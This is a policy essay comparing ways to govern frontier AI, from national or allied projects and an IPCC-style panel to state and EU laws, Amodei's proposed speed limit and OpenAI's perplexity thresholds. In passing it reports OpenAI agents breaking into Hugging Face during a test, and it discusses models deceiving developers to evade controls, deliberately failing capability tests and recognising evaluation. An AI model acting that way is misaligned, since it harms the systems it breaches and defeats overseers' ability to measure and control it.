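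A national project on the Manhattan model wouldn't need to share or to ban private research. Congress gave the US government a legal monopoly over atomic energy only in 1946, after the bombs were built. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the United States is unlikely to nationalise its AI companies. Buying them would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would face strong legal and political opposition.

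Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the main Western companies. He bases it on the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allied countries share the cost and receive access according to what they contribute. The partners would first buy one generation of advanced chips to train one frontier model, and would invest more if this pilot went well. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others. Licensed companies could adapt the finished models and sell access to them.

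Belfield says this would not ban private frontier training, but he suggests chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a set period. Private developers could then build smaller models or adapt the partnership's, but they couldn't keep up at the frontier. This would be close to a ban for them, and governments could impose it without a public vote on a ban.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for safety, legitimacy and three other qualities, the national one first for security, and private ones first only for feasibility. These rankings are his judgement rather than measurements. His case also relies on cost. He expected that within a decade a frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion and the computers about ten times as much, sums few companies could afford alone. So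 far the leading companies have kept raising the money.

### Would one project be safer than several?

A simple argument for a single project is that it gives disaster fewer chances. Suppose that n developers each have a probability p of losing control of a dangerous system, and that their failures are independent. The probability that at least one of them loses control is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer has a 5% chance of causing an accident, the total risk is 5% with one developer and about 23% with five. Merging the five into one project would therefore increase the total risk only if that project were more than four times as accident-prone as each of them.

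These assumptions favour a merger, though. Developers use similar methods, so they may well share blind spots. If all five would succeed or fail together, having five is no more dangerous than having one. A merger would also change p, because the merged project would have different incentives, security and oversight.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines those changes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess is that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad", mostly because of the power this would give to whoever ran the merged project, but it holds this view with low confidence. On safety alone, it gives arguments both for and against a merger.

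A merger would reduce race pressure, since Western companies would no longer be trying to beat each other. Forethought expects the gain to be modest. Teams inside the project might still race, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them.

Competition can also make AI safer. Companies have reasons to look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell products that customers can trust. Anthropic, for example, reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A single project would have had no rival's disclosure to learn from. But competition didn't stop either company from running the unsafe tests.

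Inspectors could replace some of these checks, but if everyone with frontier experience worked for the project, few outsiders would know enough to find its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest the consortium could have up to nine laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though these would be harder to secure than a single site.

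Security matters more for a monopoly than for an ordinary company, because a thief who copied the finished model would break the monopoly at once. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on intelligence agencies. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI security from level 1 to level 5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To resist foreign states, a company would need level 4 or 5. Its staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, windowless offices and limits on foreign travel, which would slow research and put off recruits. Belfield thinks companies won't adopt such measures unless governments require them of their competitors too.

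But a single project would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to target than several smaller projects would. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret from the public while employing 130,000 people at its peak, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its work to the Soviet Union. Forethought thinks the US government could secure several companies by helping them or setting strict standards. A merger would probably do more to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has the means to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to try.

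Forethought also puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than the estimates of many people worried about it. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept a dangerous concentration of power to reduce it. But that person should also doubt whether a public laboratory could control what it built, and might prefer a ban that covered governments too.

### A race between states

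Forethought thinks a national or allied project would probably end the commercial race but intensify the one between the United States and China. If the United States merged its AI projects, China might merge its own and try harder to steal American models. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off their chip supply.

Supporters of a merger can reply that pooling American chips would increase the lead over China, and that a country far ahead has time to pause when its models become dangerous. This would work only if the lead grew and the government was willing to use it up. Bureaucracy might slow the project, and a government that had taken over an industry to beat China would find it hard to tell voters that it was pausing and letting China catch up.

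Belfield thinks including allies would make the project less frightening to China. It would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret plan for a surprise attack. The partners would also have to tell each other about planned training runs, and could share some of this information with China to reassure it. These are advantages over a purely American project. But the partnership would still exclude China and deny it the best chips, and Belfield accepts that China might feel threatened.

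The multinational consortium avoids this problem if China joins. It would then end the race between states as well as the one between companies, which would resolve most of Forethought's worries about the Chinese response. Hausenloy and colleagues hope the United States and China would lead it together. Belfield calls a joint project between the two "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has military uses and each country would have good reason to spy on the other. Governments' behaviour so far supports him on feasibility. A consortium that includes China therefore looks like the hardest design to achieve, but the easier ones would not end the race between states.

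Some compromises would keep part of the private sector. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and then share models slightly behind the frontier with companies that could adapt and sell them. Another option is a licence regime with no public monopoly, in which several private developers would each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

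Forethought returned to the subject in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress that it doesn't plan to take much further. One idea it considers is an "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that built a global communications satellite network. This model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. Governments might find that easier to join than a secret laboratory, but a commercial purpose could bring back some of the pressure to hurry.

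### International research without a ban

Governments could also do more research themselves and let private developers continue theirs. Frazier, an American law professor, wants an international body to study AI's risks before governments write most of their rules. The body wouldn't try to build more powerful systems.

Frazier takes car safety as his example. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists run the crash tests at an American institute funded by insurers. Regulators use the results to improve their standards, and the next cars face harder tests. He argues that AI companies have little reason to pay for similar work because finding risks seldom earns money. A national laboratory would tend to serve national ambitions. For example, the task force that planned a shared American computing resource for AI researchers wanted it to help maintain "American dominance" in the field.

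Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, so he recommends copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's experts summarise existing research rather than doing experiments, and other scientists and governments review the drafts. Its fifth assessment drew more than 142,000 comments. This process gives the reports authority even with governments that might have preferred milder conclusions, and it costs far less than a laboratory.

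The IPCC is also slow, taking six or seven years over each assessment, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. Its funding is fragile too. In 2017 the United States withdrew about $2 million, nearly half of the panel's yearly budget. Frazier accepts that an AI panel would have to report much more often, and would need steadier funding because busy AI experts might not work unpaid.

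A panel like this could start without an agreement to stop anything, which makes it the easiest of these plans to carry out. But it would not affect the commercial race, and it would need the companies' cooperation to study their newest models. Doing the research first works well for dangers like car crashes, which happen often and leave survivors and wreckage to examine, but supporters of a public monopoly fear an accident that nobody could study afterwards.

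## The case for targeted national and local rules

Supporters of targeted rules agree with Frazier that governments still have much to learn about AI, but think governments can learn while regulating. They would let different places try different rules and tighten them as the dangers become clearer.

The case for targeted national and local rules starts from two old problems in regulation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no central authority can collect it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, pointed out that nobody knows what harm a new technology will do while it is still easy to change, and that it has become hard to change by the time the harm is clear.

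In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei applies both ideas to AI. He thinks a detailed safety law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore first backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The aim was to give lawmakers evidence they could use to write stricter rules later. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing, with government power to block a release.

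Supporters of a ban can draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge, because a superintelligence might be impossible to control once it existed. Amodei himself worried in June that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

### States as laboratories

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Politicians later turned this into the phrase "laboratories of democracy".

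The facts of the case make local experiments look less appealing. A licensed company had sued a man named Liebmann for entering the ice business without a licence, so the law Brandeis defended was keeping out a competitor. Brandeis argued that the state had the right to try the policy, whether or not it was wise.

If several states try different rules, legislators elsewhere can see which ones work and copy them. A state can also correct its mistakes fairly quickly. Colorado, for example, passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and postponed its start the next year after businesses and the governor complained. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could block a similar correction.

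States and cities have long experimented with their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated DNA research in the 1970s, and states have written their own lending laws. But Brandeis's argument for such experiments assumes they can be run "without risk to the rest of the country". A bad rule on hiring software in Colorado mostly harms people in Colorado, but if a laboratory in California lost control of a superintelligence, the harm would spread beyond California, and other states could not safely watch the result and then choose a different policy.

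### Regulating uses instead of research

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the fullest case for regulating uses of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. Inventing a better method, building a product with it and getting organisations to adopt it are separate steps, and the last is usually the slowest. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors. These delays give regulators time to act before harm becomes widespread.

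Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether someone is using it to do harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords. Email filters and web browsers have more information, such as the sender's address and the site a link leads to. They therefore think the best defences against misuse are usually outside the model.

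Many ordinary harms depend on how a model is used. One model can screen job applications, provide therapy and write political advertisements, and each use raises different problems. A state can forbid AI therapy, as Illinois has, without deciding how powerful a model anyone may train.

For larger dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with non-proliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. Non-proliferation gets harder as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, and a single leak can defeat it. Resilience relies on many defences, so some can fail without disaster. Governments could fund better cybersecurity, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents and strengthen the institutions that would respond to an attack. Most of these measures would be useful even if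 Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the pace of AI.

Their argument is much weaker if AI can cause great harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which didn't require any hospital or bank to change its procedures first. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience, but better isolation at OpenAI might have stopped them too. Targeted rules can require such isolation, although most of those in force cover little of what happens inside the laboratory.

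### One developer under four laws

Suppose a company with revenue of $5 billion a year trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in the United States and Europe.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million, so the whole law applies to the company. The company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how safe a model must be, but it requires the company to follow its own framework.

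New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this provision and brought the law close to California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish a safety framework and an account of each model's abilities and risks. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which Amodei lists with the New York and California laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

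The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no minimum revenue. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its duties for developers of these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
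| **Inside the company** | Follow a published framework that covers internal use; send the state summaries of internal risks, normally every three months | Follow a similar framework | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold |
| **At release** | Publish a report on the model, its risk assessments and any outside evaluators | Publish a similar report | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; reduce systemic risks; document the model and summarise its training data |
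| **After a serious incident** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law goes furthest in regulating what happens inside AI labs. It requires a company's framework to address the risk that a model used internally might escape the company's controls. The European law mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code agree to assess risks during development as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

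Neither California nor the EU requires a company to hire an outside auditor or get permission before training a model. The European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, but California can't block a release under SB 53. Anthropic's June proposal would have gone further by requiring independent evaluation and regular reports on a company's overall risks.

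SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known failure of control so far.

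The state penalties are small for a company of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of its annual revenue, while the largest European fine would be about $150 million. The American laws probably rely less on fines than on bad publicity, whistleblowers and the risk of private lawsuits.

### What enforcement has shown so far

New York City's rule on hiring software has a longer record than any of the laws on frontier AI. Since July 2023 employers have had to commission and publish a yearly bias audit of software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part to be covered.

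The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The audit shows that a rule may accomplish little when nobody checks compliance. It also supports the claim that local rules produce evidence, since other cities now know not to let employers decide whether a rule applies to them.

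A similar problem arose under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment because the company had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and that these safeguards were missing. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Because SB 53 enforces the promises companies make in their frameworks, it gives them a reason to word those promises loosely.

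The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees another way around such laws. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its main safety policy, which he takes as proof that a company can give the state one document and run its business by another. The state may then be able to enforce only the weaker document. Having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, because a company might want to promise more than the law requires without making the extra promises enforceable.

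### Should federal law replace state laws?

Americans who favour targeted rules disagree mainly about preemption, the displacement of state law by national law. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 aimed to remove state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. It also called for a federal law to override most state AI rules, with exceptions for areas such as children's safety. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, because only Congress or the courts can do that.

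Opponents of state rules complain of a patchwork of different laws. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would also cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google.

The patchwork is so far quite small for frontier developers. New York copied much of California's law, and a company that reports every incident within the shorter deadline usually satisfies both states. The complaint about a patchwork is more persuasive for rules on hiring, lending and other everyday uses, which affect far more businesses and vary more in their definitions. Courts don't always strike down a state's rules for affecting other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from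 pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules in most areas but couldn't offer weaker protection. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. In June, Anthropic took the narrower position that preemption should be "surgical". Federal law would replace state rules on the safety functions it covered and leave matters such as consumer protection to the states.

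People who want to divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states disagree on how to do it. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, proposed leaving catastrophic risks to the federal government. The blogger thezvi would nearly reverse that division. He could accept one national rule on deepfakes, but he wants states to stay free to act on frontier AI in case Congress does too little. Fiefia's plan fits the dangers better, but it depends on a Congress that has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law. While only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered, letting states add to a federal minimum would impose little extra burden.

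California's SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

State laws make companies disclose what they are doing, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

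That September essay asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate the pace of development, and the United States to seek agreements with China. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation and proposed five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in some detail:

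1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in large banks.
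4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set the safety and security measures required at each level of ability. It could block a model that reached a level without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

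The fourth principle is a targeted rule on research. The company can still train the model and do safety work with it, but must delay one use inside the laboratory. The second and fifth are closer to a licence regime, because they would let an agency halt a company's training altogether.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him as saying it would stop the cycle of AI automation from "accelerating out of control". Some arithmetic shows how this might work. If a company needs T days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and must first wait w days, the number of generations it can complete in a year is:

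G = 365 ÷ (T + w)

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **120 days** | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| **30 days** | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| **7 days** | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait makes only a modest difference while building a model takes months. It matters far more if AI reduces that time to weeks or days, because the wait would still limit a company to about four generations a year. The formula exaggerates the effect, because staff could start on the next model during the wait with help from older ones. A company might also avoid the rule by building many slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. And capping the number of generations doesn't limit how much more capable each one is.

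Anthropic has voluntarily started a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Evaluators already work inside the company, though thezvi thinks the AI companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

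A rule that applied only to American companies could let others catch up, and a company might move its research to a country with weaker rules. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead. To protect the lead, he wants to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. The National reports that he backs three bills on these exports.

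### Too weak, or too friendly to large companies?

Casar, who sponsored the American ban bill with Sanders, rejected the plan on the day it appeared. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams. Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country paused together. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a joint pause, and finds no explanation in the essay of why he believes AI can be built safely. Casar probably disagrees with Amodei mainly on that last point.

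Some safety researchers think the speed limit is too high. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". The table partly supports him. A company that now takes 120 days to build a model could cut that to 30 days and, under a 90-day wait, still complete as many generations a year as it does now. If it built models faster than that, the rule would slow it down, but nobody knows how many more generations it would take to reach a dangerous one.

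Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scornful of Anthropic's offer of 14-day waits. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. Even if dangerous AI were six generations away, as he supposes, a 14-day wait per generation would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about as much time as Amodei said in September would be valuable.

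Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could give companies "a stamp of approval" while the danger grew. Their objection is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on measuring dangerous abilities. It affects the speed limit less, because an agency would still have to decide whether a model was significantly more capable but wouldn't have to prove that it was safe.

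Others doubt that Anthropic would support its own plan in Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm, a limit that Amodei's fifth principle rejects. Amodei has promised to make passing the principles one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's response to a bill that contains them will be better evidence of its support than the essay or the October draft.

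Critics on the other side say the plan would protect the largest companies from competition. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks called it regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. In August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he had called an earlier proposal for federal testing a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that only large laboratories could afford the lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He also complained that Amodei says little about how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

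The strength of the competition objection depends on who has to comply. A post reproduced by Hot Air claims that a draft law Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, although today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on the 2024-era chips described earlier. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million but 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion. A revenue minimum like California's would exempt the start-up. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies, and such a minimum would be an easy way to ensure that.

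Hot Air also argues that the outside evaluators would have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It offers little evidence for its claim that this is a plan to control the industry, but the conflict of interest could be real because few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. Congress could require evaluators to disclose their funding and bar them from checking companies that have paid them, or it could give the work to government staff. Government staff would be more independent, but to hire them the government would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

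The speed limit might not favour the market leader. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the industry's frontier, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. The rule would hurt Anthropic when it was ahead and help it when it was behind.

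## Whether forbidden research can be defined in law

Amodei's speed limit would apply to "significantly" more capable models, and somebody would have to define that word. Every rule on AI research raises the same difficulty, because lawmakers must describe the forbidden work before anyone has done it. A bad definition in a 90-day waiting rule wastes some time or lets a few models through. A ban that carries prison sentences needs a better definition, especially if its supporters are right that a single model past the limit could be fatal.

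Drafters can define forbidden research by its possible outcome, by the abilities a model shows in tests, or by an input such as computation. A developer can estimate computation before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. The outcome may become clear only when it is too late to prosecute anyone. Definitions that are easier to apply in advance tend to match the danger less closely.

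### Outcomes

The simplest ban would forbid any AI that could disempower humanity. MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill both contain such language, alongside other tests. This wording describes what people fear and doesn't go out of date when engineers change their methods.

Suppose a company asks its lawyer whether it may train its next model under such a law. Nobody has built a system that meets the definition, so the lawyer has no example to compare the model with. The company can find experts who put the chance of disempowerment near zero, a prosecutor can find others who put it at 20%, and no experiment will settle the matter. The law may forbid much of today's industry if "could" covers any possibility, or nothing until after the disaster if it means a proven likelihood. The lawyer would probably advise the company to collect reassuring assessments and go ahead.

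American courts might not enforce a ban on AI systems that could overpower humanity. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or to decide how much was too much. Judges would find it much harder to estimate the risk that an AI system could overpower humanity.

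Some supporters of a ban reply that a campaign slogan doesn't need the precision of a statute. The American "assault weapons" ban of 1994 had a vague popular name, but its text listed particular guns, features such as bayonet mounts, and magazines that held more than ten rounds. The law was precise enough for courts to apply, but it wasn't effective. Manufacturers removed the listed features and sold very similar rifles. Many of those features had little to do with how deadly a gun was, and some powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

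Others think legal definitions won't matter much. If the leaders of the United States and China came to fear superintelligence, they could publish a list of forbidden activities, ban any new route to the same result, and back the ban with military force. Governments might deter each other that way, but each would still have to control its own companies and researchers, which in the United States means using courts and written law.

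As a compromise, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except for peaceful and a few other permitted purposes, and also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to track. A new poison is therefore illegal as a weapon even before anyone lists it. The ban can depend on purpose because people who make nerve gas usually intend to have a weapon. AI companies don't intend to disempower humanity, so a ban based on purpose wouldn't cover their doing so by accident, which is what supporters of a ban fear most.

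### Measured abilities

A law could instead forbid models that pass certain tests, such as unaided completion of a break-in to a well-defended network or a month of AI research. Judges would then have a test result to consider. A company's lawyer would want to know which version of the model counts, what tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and who runs the test.

All of these details can change the result. A model that fails a test on its own may pass with better software around it, which a company could add afterwards. Companies now want high scores because they help sell products, but under a ban they would want low ones and have little reason to look hard for hidden abilities. They might train a model to fail the official tests, and someone could later recover the ability with a little fine-tuning. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI's chief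 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this to become more common.

Rules based on tests can also forbid too much. A model that helps chemists design safer drugs may score well on a test of skill with poisons. A test broad enough to identify human-level intelligence might flag products that millions of people already use.

Timing is the worst problem for a ban on research, because a model that fails the legal test after training already exists and someone can steal it. Regulators could require developers to test models at intervals during training and stop at the first bad result. This would help if abilities grew smoothly, but developers have often failed to predict when new ones would appear, and a model can become much more capable in the later stages of training, after its last test.

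### Computation

Applying a compute threshold takes only simple arithmetic, and the room for argument is mainly about which computation to count. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into two. But a company might use a large, legal model to generate training data for a smaller one, a method known as distillation, and so obtain much of the larger model's ability with far less computation.

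A fixed threshold also allows more capable systems each year as algorithms improve. MIRI's team cites a threefold yearly gain, which means that after three years a given amount of computation can do what used to take 3³ = 27 times as much. If the gain is sixfold, the factor is 6³ = 216. To keep forbidding the same level of capability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by that factor. The table shows the results of this division for 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the American ban bill, assuming the same chips as before and a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

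| Yearly gain in efficiency | Factor after three years | Threshold that forbids the same ability | Chips needed to reach it in a month | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.8 times** | 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | $2.4 million |
| **3 times** | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 370 | $510,000 |
| **6 times** | 216 | 4.6 × 10²² | 46 | $64,000 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At those rates, efficiency improves 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, or about 6 to 150 times over three years. Other researchers have argued that much of the gain appears only in very large models, so a small developer would benefit less than the table implies. But Epoch's estimate leaves out improvements made after the first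 stage of training, such as teaching models to reason step by step. About four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024, university researchers could add a similar skill to an existing model for less than $5,000.

The official who adjusted the American bill's threshold each year would have to guess the rate. If the official assumed threefold a year and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would forbid runs one-eighth the size of the dangerous ones. In the bottom row, a threshold low enough to work would also apply to hospitals and university departments that rent 46 chips to study medical scans or the weather.

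As fewer chips are needed, a ban has to rely less on controlling machines and more on controlling ideas, as MIRI's draft does. This change could come quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's view that simple ideas in this field have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could help find an avalanche of them as soon as 2027.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

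OpenAI has suggested a measurement that would register some of these better ideas. On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his legislative principles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two of their own in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

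Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposal goes further than Amodei's plan, which has no ceiling. The thresholds are only a proposed industry standard for now, but each would be a moratorium if a government made it law. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the text leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, calling for an international authority with power to inspect and restrict projects above a threshold of capability or computing resources.

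The proposed basis for the thresholds is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. The score depends on the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Averaged over N tokens, this gives the log-perplexity:

L = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better.

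Pachocki (2026) disclosed OpenAI's scores in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before the company's proposal. The test passage was a snapshot of the company's own computer code that the models hadn't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below shows the scores as probabilities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

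| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities reported at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| **0.99** (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| **0.91** (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| **0.76** | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| **0.68 to 0.70** | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major new abilities |

Measuring perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because a better algorithm lowers the score even if the developer uses no more computation. A developer can also track the score during training. Research on earlier language models found that perplexity predicted their behaviour better than their size or training computation did.

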